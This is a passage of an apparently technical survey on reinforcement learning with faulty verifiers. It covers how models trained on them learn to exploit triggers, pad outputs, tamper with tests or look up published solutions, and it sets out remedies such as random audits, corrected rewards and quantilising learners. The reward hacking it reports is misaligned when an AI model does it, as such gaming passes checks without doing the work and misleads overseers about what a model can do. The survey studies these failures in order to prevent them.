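Gupta and Joshi consider the question open, because the experiments differ in their prompts, clipping and models. Random rewards don't help in every setting. In Rad and colleagues' experiment, random rewards raised the share of solved Python problems by only 0.6 percentage points. When Plesner and colleagues flipped the verdicts in half of all groups, the average reward of Qwen3 8B rose from 0.49 to a peak of 0.60 but ended near 0.35. The peak doesn't show that the model learned from random verdicts, because it could have learned to format its answers from the penalty for a missing code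 block, which was still correct.

The dispute also affects how much to trust other experiments on noisy verifiers. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that train a model, 44 use one from the Qwen family. They warn that contamination casts doubt on every result obtained with Qwen2.5-Math on MATH-500 or AIME 2024, since almost any reward can appear to work on those tests.

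## Training when the verifier's errors are systematic

Random flips mostly slow training down, because the verifier makes them equally often whatever the model writes. But many real errors depend on the answer. If a verifier accepts every wrong answer that contains a certain phrase, the model can learn to use the phrase, and the false positive rate then rises during training. A run can therefore end badly even if the verifier's average error rate was low before training.

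### How a rare error can take over

Suppose a model starts with 20% of its answers right, and 0.1% of its answers are wrong ones that contain the phrase. The verifier makes no other mistakes. A designer who checks 1,000 answers before training can expect to find one error, and J is above 0.99. If the error rates stayed fixed, the delay would be too small to notice. But suppose training doubles the odds of the phrase every 10,000 answers:

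| Answers so far | Share of new answers with the phrase | Corruption budget C | C predicted from the initial rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.2% | 14 | 10 |
| 100,000 | 51% | 10,000 | 100 |
| 200,000 | 99.9% | 100,000 | 200 |
| 1,000,000 | 100% | 900,000 | 1,000 |

Once the model uses the phrase in every answer, each further answer adds 1 to C, so C grows in proportion to the number of trials. A guarantee based on C then doesn't rule out the model losing everything. The problem is visible earlier in the worst-action budget C∞. From the start, C∞ equals the number of trials, because the model could have used the phrase on any of them.

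### When training favours the error

A phrase that always passes won't necessarily spread, because right answers earn the same reward. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, work out when it does. They assume that the verifier accepts every right answer and that training follows the exact gradient of the acceptance rate. Let s_G, s_H and s_N be the directions in which the model's parameters must move to make right, wrongly accepted and rejected answers more likely. Let q be the share of accepted answers that are wrong. Then q grows if and only if

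(s_H − s_G) · (s_G − s_N) + q · |s_H − s_G|² > 0.

The first term is positive if the changes that favour right answers over rejected ones also favour wrongly accepted answers over right ones. The second term is never negative, and for given directions it increases with q, so a rise in q can speed up further rises.

The simplest case has one question with three possible answers, each with its own logit. The first term is then −1 and the second is 2q, so the wrongly accepted answer gains probability relative to the right one only if it is already more common. A wrongly accepted phrase that starts at 0.1% would lose probability relative to right answers that start at 20%.

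The phrase has an advantage when there are many questions, because it works on all of them, while each question has its own right answer. Suppose the model has to learn the right answers to M questions separately, but a single logit controls the phrase everywhere. The phrase then becomes more likely relative to the right answers if its probability is more than 1/M times theirs. With the numbers above, this takes just over 200 questions. Assuming that the model learns each answer separately exaggerates the danger, because a model that learns a general method also improves on many questions at once.

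In simulated bandits, Moya and colleagues found that the change in accuracy during training depended on the starting value of q. From q = 0.1, accuracy and reward rose together. From q = 0.3, accuracy rose and then fell, and from q = 0.5 it fell throughout. They also trained a small language model, Qwen2-0.5B, with a verifier that checked only part of each answer. They had first fine-tuned the model on examples, of which 30% were right and 30% were wrong but would pass the verifier. After 20 rounds of GRPO, 99.4% of the model's answers to test questions passed the verifier, but only 2.2% were right.

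A monitor can't detect such a failure from the training record alone. Moya and colleagues prove that the prompts, answers, verdicts and gradients have the same distribution whether all the accepted answers are correct or some are wrong. The two-world argument behind the no-free-lunch theorem applies here too, so a monitor needs some outside information about which answers are correct.

This theory doesn't cover GRPO's normalised updates. If one answer in a group of eight passes, its advantage is 2.65, and if four pass, each has an advantage of 1. If GRPO didn't divide by the standard deviation, these advantages would be 0.875 and 0.5. Normalisation therefore gives relatively more weight to a lone pass, which on a hard question is more likely to be a false positive. Gupta and Joshi consider the lack of a theory of exploitable errors for group-normalised training the largest gap in the field.

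### Delay, plateau and collapse

The most detailed evidence comes from arithmetic, where a program can compute the true reward exactly. Egashira and colleagues trained two language models to add and subtract three to six decimal numbers. Each run had up to 500 updates, and each update used four answers to each of 64 new questions. With an exact verifier, accuracy during training rose from about 20% to about 90%. They then built one error at a time into the verifier. The table shows how often the trained models answered new questions correctly on the first attempt.

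| Error in the verifier | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% | Ideal |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% | Delay |
| Rejects half of right answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% | Delay |
| Rejects right answers in a common format | 85.2% | 93.0% | Delay |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% | Plateau |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% | Plateau |
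| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% | Collapse |

In a delay, accuracy rises more slowly but ends up close to that of a clean run, although OLMo was still 13 points below the clean run when the verifier rejected half of its right answers. In a plateau, accuracy stops rising too early, and in a collapse it falls.

When the verifier accepted approximate answers, nearly every answer passed by about the 50th update. The answers in a group then had equal rewards, so there was little left to learn from. When the keyword was "Certainly", the models opened with it and then mostly reasoned correctly, but when it was "python", they wrote something resembling a program and made up its output.

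A model can plateau in training and still be able to solve the problems. The Qwen model trained with "Certainly" solved 90% of the questions when given 16 attempts at each, compared with 91% after clean training. OLMo solved 83% after training with "Certainly" and 96% after clean training.

Two further experiments show why the initial error rate is a poor guide to the outcome of training. In one, the verifier accepted approximate answers only if they erred on one side, for example if they were too high. This halved the range of wrong answers it accepted, but the models did worse than when it accepted errors on both sides, probably because the reward now pushed them to overestimate or underestimate. In the other, the verifier rejected every right answer written in English. The false negative rate started near 100%, so J was close to zero, but this only delayed learning. Qwen learned to answer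 in Chinese, and OLMo learned to mislead the program that identified the language.

### Which errors the model learns to exploit

Egashira and colleagues explain the difference between the keywords with what they call conditional advantage, the average advantage that answers containing the trigger would have under the true reward. A positive value means these answers are right more often than others.

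They tested it with 51 three-word phrases, each of which appeared in 5% to 15% of OLMo's answers before training. In each run, the verifier accepted every answer that contained one of the phrases. Four of the runs illustrate the pattern:

| Trigger | Initial frequency | Conditional advantage | Final true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 |
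| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 0.68 |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 0.72 |

Common phrases with a negative conditional advantage tended to cause a collapse, while rarer ones faded before they did harm. Phrases with a positive conditional advantage spread along with correct answers and caused a plateau, even if they were rare at first. Gupta and Joshi's summary that the loss follows the product of frequency and conditional advantage is too simple, because the product is about −0.008 for the harmless phrase "let me verify" and +0.011 for "add the first", which led to a loss of nearly 20 points.

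A systematic error can do less harm if it occurs only some of the time. When the verifier accepted answers containing "python" only half the time, the models didn't exploit the error and training was almost normal. These answers were nearly always wrong, so they earned about 0.5 on average, while right answers always earned 1. Once a model's average reward passed 0.5, training discouraged answers containing "python". When the error occurred 80% of the time, right answers still earned slightly more, but training was much slower, and the Qwen run headed towards collapse before starting to recover after about 100 updates. When the error always occurs, both kinds of answer earn 1, so the reward doesn't favour the right one. Gupta and Joshi attribute the 50% result to a low conditional advantage, but that measure uses the true reward, so it doesn't depend on how often the error occurs.

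The outcome also depends on the model. Although OLMo3-32B showed the same three patterns in a shorter run, an instruction-tuned Qwen model never wrote "python" during training, so the error tied to that word had no effect. The Qwen model did collapse under most versions of the approximate-answer error. All these errors were artificial and confined to one task, so the experiments show that such outcomes are possible but don't measure how common they are.

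How a verifier ranks answers may predict the outcome of training better than its error rate does. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to explain why an access rule had allowed or blocked a request. A program could compute exactly which facts had mattered, so each explanation could be given an exact score. Training on this score raised it from 0.73 to 0.87. One faulty verifier checked that an explanation included enough facts but did not penalise irrelevant ones. Trained on that verifier, the model padded its explanations with irrelevant facts, and the verifier's score reached 0.94 while the true score fell to 0.67.

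Before training, they measured how often each verifier preferred the worse of two explanations, and whether it scored explanations too high or too low on average. Verifiers that made more ranking errors tended to do more harm, especially if they also scored too high. Verifiers with wrong scores but nearly correct rankings did little harm. A second implementation showed the same pattern, but the size of the harm differed. The loss from the padding error was 0.22 in the original runs and between 0.02 and 0.10 in ten repeats, so the method can help choose between verifiers but can't yet predict the size of the loss.

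### Errors that stay with their question

A wrong reference answer is also a persistent error, but the model can't exploit it on other questions. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* studied reference answers drawn from the mistakes of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the model being trained. After the removal of the 16.4% of these labels that were actually correct, training on wrong labels alone scored 8.5 to 10 points lower than training on correct ones, and about the same as rewarding any answer in the required format. Earlier work had found little harm from the same labels, but with the correct ones still included.

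On each affected question, the verifier rejects the right answer and accepts a mistake the model already tends to make. J is below zero for that question, so training strengthens the mistake. If only a tenth of the labels are wrong, training on most questions still moves the model in the right direction. The loss rose steadily with the share of wrong labels, from 1.5 points at 10% to 9.8 at 100%, so the average error rate is a useful guide to the loss here.

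With half the labels wrong, five training algorithms modified to correct for random flips did about as well as ordinary GRPO and ended more than 3 points below training on clean labels on MATH-500. Human errors had a similar effect. Of 600 sampled exercises in translating questions into database queries, 372 had faulty annotations, and training on the uncorrected versions gave 5% to 12% lower accuracy than training on the corrected ones.

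Incomplete test suites do less harm, at least in short runs. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, trained a small coding model on 250 Python tasks, using either their original tests (about three per task) or a larger set (about 105), with five runs of 400 updates for each. Training reward was 8.4 points higher with the original tests, but on new tasks the models trained on the larger set scored only 0.2 points higher, with an upper confidence limit of 0.75.

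False positives became only slightly more common during training. Of the programs that passed the original tests, 14.5% failed the larger test set in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last. A right and a wrong program that both pass receive the same reward, so GRPO does not favor the wrong one. The wrong programs also had little in common. On the task that produced the most, all 55 confirmed cases were different. About half of the apparent false positives were correct programs that failed because of faults in the larger test set.

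By testing 16 programs per task before training, Zhang could predict on which tasks the verifier would reward incorrect programs. These predictions had a rank correlation of 0.80 with the false positives rewarded during training. Two other small models gave similar results, but a model that is larger or trained for longer might still find a verifier fault it can exploit repeatedly.

These differences explain why one paper can call an imperfect verifier "good enough" while another calls noisy data "destructive". Gupta and Joshi point out that the first conclusion comes from random flips and the second from wrong labels that match the model's own mistakes. Exploitable errors are a third kind, and they also occur with real verifiers. With one language-model judge, 94% of the trained model's outputs became the same stock phrase. With another, five of ten runs collapsed, mostly to empty answers.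 But the model has to find the fault before it can exploit it, and in an experiment where models could tamper with the tests, only two of eight learned to do so without having seen examples.

### Measured error rates

Gupta and Joshi collected error rates for many verifiers. Rules that compare a final answer with a reference mostly err by rejecting right answers, while language-model judges often accept wrong ones. The last column of the table is calculated from the other two.

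| Verifier and material | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based checker, MATH-500 | 0% | 10.4% | 0.90 |
| Language-model judge, MATH-500 | 33.6% | 16.2% | 0.50 |
| AceMath-7B reward model, mathematics | 2.0% | 39.2% | 0.59 |
| Weak judge, medical criteria | 10.3% | 6.8% | 0.83 |
| Weak judge, science criteria | 19.8% | 4.4% | 0.76 |

How often a checker rejects correct answers also depends on the subject and the checker's settings. Rule-based checkers reject 7% to 14% of correct answers in mathematics, but 42% to 65% in general science. Four configurations of common mathematics checkers accepted from 54% to 95% of the same set of correct answers written in different forms.

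Unit tests tend to err by accepting incorrect programs. In one audit, an automated attacker found a known-wrong program that passed the tests on 28.5% of the software tasks it tried. Tests written by language models can also reject correct programs. When models wrote extra tests to catch the wrong programs, 62% of those tests wrongly rejected the reference solution.

These rates come from fixed sets of answers, and a model in training may produce different answers. Short texts with no content raised the average false positive rate of one older judge, Llama-3-70B, to 81%. Verifiers may also become less accurate as the model improves. In a study outside reinforcement learning, a verifier without reference answers accepted 32% of wrong answers from a weak model and 83% from a strong one. It rejected 49% of right answers to the hardest questions and 0.6% of those to the easiest. When models trained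 on their own majority vote, the reward's accuracy fell from about 80% to 48% within 260 updates, while the average reward kept rising. Gupta and Joshi regard such a decline during training as a hypothesis for verifiers that have reference answers.

The error rates are also hard to estimate during training because errors on the same question tend to occur together. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) examined 24,998 groups of eight answers. At the correlation of 0.53 mentioned earlier, eight verdicts provide about as much information about the error rate as 1.7 independent ones.

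### Agents on long tasks

A language model that works as an agent takes many steps before a verifier judges the result, which gives it more ways to pass without doing the task. In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen Team (2026) studied this problem by training a coding agent to fix software bugs and checking its record of actions for forbidden shortcuts, such as looking up the published solution. The team had already reported this experiment when Gupta and Joshi wrote in October 2026 that nobody had yet studied the problem in training.

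Across three sets of test tasks, the trained agent passed an average of 68.8% of attempts, 40.2% without a shortcut and 28.6% with one. During training, its overall pass rate stayed high, but its rate of passes without a shortcut fell sharply towards the end. A second agent, which lost reward for using shortcuts, passed 61.1% of attempts overall and 60.5% without a shortcut.

An earlier version of the agent retrieved an existing solution in only 4.3% of attempts, but 72% of those passed, compared with 60% of all attempts and 41% of attempts that tampered with the evaluation. Training was therefore likely to reinforce retrieval more strongly than tampering, even though retrieval was rarer. An average error rate would hide this difference.

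Faulty tests also affect agents that take no shortcuts. In *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) checked 2,001 tasks from SWE-Gym, a collection of real software bugs. In 55% of the tasks, at least one test rejected correct repairs, often because it required something the task description didn't mention. Of the repairs that passed the tests on the tasks they kept for training, 26% were wrong.

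Many developers drop tasks that a model never solves. In a training set of 512 tasks, 74% of the never-solved tasks had tests that rejected correct repairs, but GRPO learned almost nothing from these tasks because every attempt got a reward of 0. Most of the faulty tasks that affected training were ones the model sometimes solved. These made up 17% of the set and produced nearly 20% of the groups of attempts with any learning signal. Replacing or fixing faulty tasks raised success by 2.4 and 2.7 points on two sets of new tasks, averaged over three runs. Dropping the never-solved tasks gave no such improvement. The experiment can't distinguish whether the gain came from removing misleading rewards or from including hard tasks with sound tests.

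Zhang and colleagues then added tests that caught about a quarter of the false positives. This lowered the reward on the affected tasks by 13 points but did not detectably change success on new tasks. When the agent trained without the added tests, the share of its passing repairs that they would have rejected stayed at about 19%. So over 80 updates the agent had not learned to exploit these faults, much like the small coding models on short Python tasks.

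The longer a task is, the more its tests can diverge from the intended result. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 30 programming tasks, ranging from a small file reader to an operating system. The best agents passed nearly all the tests they could see but did worse on hidden tests of the same requirements, and the gap was larger for smaller models. Zhang reports that the gap grew by 28 points for each tenfold increase in the amount of code. These results come from finished agents, so they don't show how much of the gap came from training.

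Rewarding each step instead of the final result would require a verifier that can tell where a run went wrong. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026), the best judge found the first mistake in only 27% of software runs and 32% of computer-use runs. The runs had 20 to 200 steps, and accuracy was lower on longer runs.

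## What independent checks of the reward can recover

If a persistent error makes every trial look the same in two worlds, the learner can't tell them apart however many trials it runs, and averaging the readings or voting over them doesn't help. It needs an observation whose distribution differs between the worlds, usually one that the fault doesn't affect. Testing the workshop camera on ten parts known to be defective provided such an observation.

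### Seeing a state from elsewhere

In a corrupt reward Markov decision process, the learner normally sees only the reward of its current state. Everitt and colleagues also study decoupled feedback, where a learner in state s gets a reading of the reward of a randomly drawn state s′, often different from s. Some pairs of states may give no reading. Readings taken in a corrupt state can't be trusted, whichever state they are about, while readings taken in sound states are true. For example, the house robot could ask someone in the kitchen whether standing in the shower is useful.

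The theorem applies when at most q states are corrupt and the learner can get from any state to any other. Under these conditions, the learner can find every true reward in finite expected time if each state's reward is visible either from a state known to be safe or from more than 2q states.

1. A reading from a safe state is true, so one is enough.
2. Otherwise at least 2q + 1 states give a reading of s′. At most q of these readings are false, so at least q + 1 are true, and the true ones all agree. A false value gets at most q votes, so the majority is right.
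3. The learner still has to collect the readings. If the best route to any state takes at most D steps on average, a learner on that route arrives within 2D steps at least half the time. A learner that picks among A actions at random follows the route for 2D steps with a probability of at least 1/A^(2D). Its expected wait to reach a given state is therefore at most 4D · A^(2D) steps.
4. Each visit yields a reading of s′ with probability 1/n, and there are n² pairs of states, so collecting every reading takes at most 4D · A^(2D) · n³ steps on average.

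For ten states, two actions and a D of 3, this limit is 768,000 steps. It is this large because the learner in the proof moves at random. Once the learner knows the true rewards, it faces an ordinary reinforcement learning problem. Everitt and colleagues show that the loss per step now shrinks to zero for the Bayesian learner that maximises expected true reward. With ordinary feedback, that learner could lose 1 − 1/n per step.

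With only 2q observers, the vote can fail. If q report 1 and the other q report 0, either half could be the corrupt one.

The smallest example has two states, rewards of 0 or 1, and at most one corrupt state (q = 1). From both states, the learner reads a reward of 0 for the first state and 1 for the second. If either value were false, both states would have given a false reading, so both would be corrupt. The true rewards must therefore be 0 and 1, whereas ordinary feedback left three possibilities. The theorem requires three observing states because that number guarantees an answer even when they disagree. Two are enough here because they agree. When q + 1 states give the same reading, at least one of them is not corrupt, so the reading is correct. If the two states had given different readings for the same state, the learner could not have known which was correct.

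In ordinary reinforcement learning, the learner observes each state's reward only from that state, so the condition is met only if corruption is ruled out in every state. A learner that infers rewards by watching a person act sees evidence mainly about nearby states, which may be too few. Everitt and colleagues think stories and careful human evaluations are more promising, because stories can describe any situation from almost anywhere and the learner can receive the evaluations back in the laboratory, which is a safe state.

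The theorem covers errors that depend on where the learner is. It doesn't cover a supervisor's mistaken belief that showering is useful, because the robot hears the same mistake in every room. Without a limit on the number of corrupt states, the learner can't tell a world where all the readings are true from one where they are all consistently false.

### Observers with the same fault

A majority vote is only as good as the limit q, and that limit is hard to justify when the observers resemble one another. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured this for nine language-model judges. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39. For k observers with an average correlation of φ, the effective number of votes is

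k / (1 + (k − 1)φ),

which gives about 2.2 here. All nine judges were wrong on 5.1% of the items, or 51 in total. Independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. The judges had a bias in common: half of the mistakes on these items came from wrongly giving the label "contradiction".

In a made-up example, nine judges vote on each question. If each judge errs independently on 20% of questions, the majority is wrong on 2% of them. If each judge still errs on 20% of questions, but all nine make the same mistake on 10% of questions and their other errors are independent, the majority is wrong on 10.1%. Adding more judges of the same kind can't bring this below 10%. On the questions where all the judges make the same mistake, the theorem's q equals the number of observers.

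Better ways of combining judges' votes recover little of what is lost when the judges are correlated. Gupta and Joshi report that other ways of combining the nine judges' votes closed at most 11% of the gap to independent voting. Another method, which estimates what the judges have in common, beat majority voting on most benchmarks. Neither approach has been tested in a reinforcement learning experiment.

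### A model that votes on its own answers

Some developers train a language model without reference answers by rewarding whichever answer is most common in a group, with all the votes coming from the same model. This can work at first, because the reward can be right even when the majority answer is wrong. Gupta and Joshi describe a case where only 37% of the majority answers were correct at the start, but 92% of the rewards were, because most wrong answers differed from the majority answer and so earned no reward. On small sets of questions, this training raised one model's score on a mathematics competition from 12.9 to 40.2. In longer runs on large sets, the model tends to become more confident in its mistakes. In one of these runs, the share of right answers fell from 44.0% to 2.4% while the reward rose.

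Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Belief Misleads*, traced the collapse to the wrong labels. Training on majority answers improved three Qwen3 models and then quickly made them worse, but leaving out the questions with a wrong majority kept training stable. That remedy requires knowing which majorities are wrong, so they asked which true labels are most useful to obtain. They measured this by the distance between the advantages a group's answers would receive under the true label and the advantages they receive under the majority vote.

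Suppose five of eight answers agree. If all eight are wrong, the true advantages are all zero, and their distance from the advantages given by the vote is 2.8. If the five are wrong and the other three are right, the true advantages are the exact opposite of the vote's, and the distance is 5.7. If the five are right, the distance is zero and the label changes nothing. Labels for the questions with the largest distances prevented collapse, but the same number of labels for random questions did not. Calculating the distance requires the label, so Wang and colleagues trained a small classifier to predict it. With labels for 20% of questions, their method did consistently better than majority voting and closed much of the gap to training with every label.

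Whether a formal proof succeeds depends on very different things from the model's vote. In *JURY-RL* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2026), the vote proposes one answer per group and a separate system tries to prove it in Lean. If the proof succeeds, the answers that match it are rewarded. If it fails, the answer may be wrong or the system may not have found a proof. The method then lowers the reward of the majority answer and favours the more common of the remaining answers, so that an unproved consensus never gains. For one of the three models trained, the average score over nine benchmarks was 35.40, compared with 35.56 for training on reference answers.

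This check also errs, because Lean verifies the formal statement but not its translation from the original question. Gupta and Joshi report that about 15% of the answers the system accepts are wrong. Even much weaker checks can help, depending on how the designer uses them. In another experiment they cite, only 25% to 39% of the answers that a tool accepted were right. Giving those answers extra weight in the vote still beat plain majority voting in all 15 comparisons, but discarding every answer the tool rejected made the results worse.

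### A trusted verifier for some of the answers

In their arithmetic experiments, Egashira and colleagues tested occasional checks against exploitable errors by replacing the faulty verifier with the exact one on some updates. Using the exact verifier on one update in ten was enough to make the errors that had caused a plateau cause only a delay. For the "python" trigger, one in ten slowed the collapse only slightly, but one in two prevented it.

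The models usually kept using the trigger and learned to combine it with correct reasoning, so the faulty verifier's false positive rate still rose to 1 in most cases. Once every answer contains the trigger and passes the faulty verifier, the model learns only from the exact updates, so it learns the task at a fraction of the normal speed.

An exact update in ten may fail because it leaves the wrong answer profitable. An answer that always triggers the error earns 1 on nine updates and 0 on the tenth, for an average of 0.9. Wang (2026), in *Decision-Observable Reinforcement Learning*, studied a way to remove this profit with few checks. The designer checks a random 5% of answers and uses

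corrected reward = free reward + (true reward − free reward) / 0.05

for those, and the free reward for the rest. Take a wrong answer with a free reward of 0.6. It earns 0.6 in 19 cases out of 20 and −11.4 in the other, so its average is zero, which is its true reward. The correction works for persistent errors as well as random ones because the checked answers are a random sample. Its price is variance, which is small only where the free reward is close to the true one.

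In the experiment, a small language model solved arithmetic problems, and each prompt included a classmate's suggestion that was right 30% of the time. Half of the free reward came from a predictor of correctness and half from agreeing with the suggestion. The table shows the final accuracy, averaged over three runs.

| Reward used in training | Answers checked | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Free reward only | 0% | 32% |
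| True reward where checked, free reward elsewhere | 5% | 32% |
| True reward where checked, free reward elsewhere | 20% | 45% |
| Corrected reward | 5% | 97% |
| Checked answers only | 5% | 98% |
| True reward | 100% | 98% |

The second row fails because 95% of the average reward still comes from the faulty signal, so copying the suggestion is still rewarded. The two high-accuracy rows with 5% of answers checked differ mainly in speed, with the model learning faster under the corrected reward. But the predictor in the free reward had required 4,096 checked answers, about three times the roughly 1,290 checked during training. The sums were also easy and the fault was artificial, so 5% isn't a general recommendation.

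### What a check is worth for its price

Wang also proves a lower bound on how much checking a learner must do. The learner can use audits, each of which reveals a hidden fact about the task, and a final check, which reveals whether the outcome was right.

Suppose a shaft runs through four closed gearboxes, each of which either reverses its direction or doesn't, and a learner has to predict which way the far end turns. Each gearbox has an indicator light that is right 80% of the time, so the correlation between a light and its gearbox is μ = 0.6, but these lights are mixed in with many others. If the learner knows everything except which of L lights belongs to the first gearbox, opening that gearbox gives at most μ² = 0.36 nats of information about which light it is. Checking only which way the far end turns gives at most μ⁸, or 0.017 nats, because the result depends on all four gearboxes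 and the correlation is therefore μ⁴.

Wang compares the learner's records with those from a world in which the first gearbox is unrelated to any light. Whatever mixture of purchases the learner makes, it can't gain information faster than the best single design allows. To predict well wherever the light is, it has to identify the right one among L, and this takes a minimum amount of information. On average over the possible lights, therefore,

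expected cost ≥ (¾ · ln L − ln 2) / (most nats per unit of price).

The next table uses the prices in Wang's simulations, where a trial costs 0.01, an audit 0.1 and a final check 1.

| Purchases on each trial | Price | Information (at most) | Nats per unit of price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open the first gearbox | 0.11 | 0.36 | 3.3 |
| Final check only | 1.01 | 0.017 | 0.017 |
| Open the other three, plus a final check | 1.31 | 0.36 | 0.27 |

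With 29 candidate lights, a learner that buys only final checks must spend at least 110, while the bound for a learner that can also buy audits is 0.56. In simulations where the learner had to find all four lights among 32 and certify its answer, the typical cost was 21,388 with final checks alone and 246 with audits. With a single gearbox, the costs were 482 and 54, and the prices alone explain that difference. Even with audits, the learner needs at least one final check to find out which way the motor turns.

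The bound applies when the learner must capture most of the small advantage the lights offer. Someone who uses all four lights predicts the direction correctly 56.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, so a designer who can accept a loss of 0.065 per trial needs no information.

The same ratio can compare a cheap noisy check with a costly accurate one. In Wang's analysis, a final check with equal false positive and false negative rates requires about 1/J² times as many trials as an exact one, in line with the rule for random flips. The quantity to compare is therefore

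J² / (cost of a trial + price of the check).

Suppose one check has a J of 0.5 and a price of 1, and the other is exact and has a price of 10.

| Cost of running a trial | Cheap check | Accurate check |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.083 | 0.083 |
| 20 | 0.012 | 0.033 |

If trials are free, the cheap check provides 2.5 times as much information for the same money. If each trial is a long run by a coding agent, the accurate check is better, because an unreliable verdict wastes the money spent on the run. This comparison holds only for random errors with known rates. When success is rare, false positives make the cheap check worse than J² suggests. If a persistent error hides the difference between two worlds, the check provides no information about which one is real.

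### Choosing at random among good-looking states

A learner with no independent check can still avoid relying on a single observed reward. The quantilising learner of Everitt and colleagues visits every state, lists those with an observed reward of at least δ, picks one of them at random and stays there. The bound on its loss uses the same assumptions as their negative result for Bayesian learners: at most q of the n states are corrupt, the learner can reach any state and stay in it, and high rewards are common.

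1. Let m be the number of states on the list. The learner picks a sound one with a probability of at least 1 − q/m, and then earns at least δ per step.
2. Because high rewards are common, m is at least (1 − δ)n.
3. The expected true reward per step is therefore at least δ · (1 − q/((1 − δ)n)). This is highest at δ = 1 − √(q/n), which gives

loss per step ≤ 1 − (1 − √(q/n))².

The limit is 0.06 if 0.1% of states are corrupt, 0.19 if 1% are, and 0.53 if 10% are. If two of 100 states are corrupt, the limit is 0.26, while the Bayesian learners could lose 0.99.

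This protection permanently reduces the learner's reward when the rewards are clean. A designer who allows for 1% corruption sets δ to 0.9. If the rewards are evenly spread and all the readings are true, the learner then averages about 0.95 per step instead of a possible 1. Allowing for 10% corruption raises this shortfall from 0.05 to 0.16.

Choosing randomly among actions doesn't give the same protection. If one action leads to a good state and 99 lead to the same corrupt one, a learner that randomises over actions nearly always ends up in the corrupt state, while a quantilising learner picks each state half the time.

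Everitt and colleagues tested the idea on a grid of 25 tiles. One faulty tile showed a reward of 1 but was worth 0, one to four goal tiles were worth 0.9, and the empty tiles were worth 0.1. The table shows the average true reward over 100 runs of a million steps. The last column is calculated for an even choice between the goal tiles and the faulty one.

| Goal tiles | Q-learning | Quantilising, δ = 0.2 | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.8 | Even choice |
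|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.38 | 0.13 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.03 | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.72 |

With two or four goal tiles, the results are close to what an even choice would give. With one goal tile, they are well below that, so the simulated learner must have settled on the faulty tile more often than the definition implies. Individual runs varied widely because a learner that stays on one tile earns either 0.9 or nothing. High rewards were rare in this grid, so the theoretical limit doesn't apply to it.

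Most real tasks don't let a learner earn reward by staying in one state. Everitt and colleagues extend the method to choosing among policies that collect their rewards in different states, but the guarantee is much weaker and they describe the algorithm as unsuitable for practical use. How well the approach might work depends on how much more observed reward the faulty option gives than the good ones. In the boat race, circling in the lagoon scored only about 20% more than winning, so they suggest that a learner that gave up that much observed reward could choose from many winning policies.
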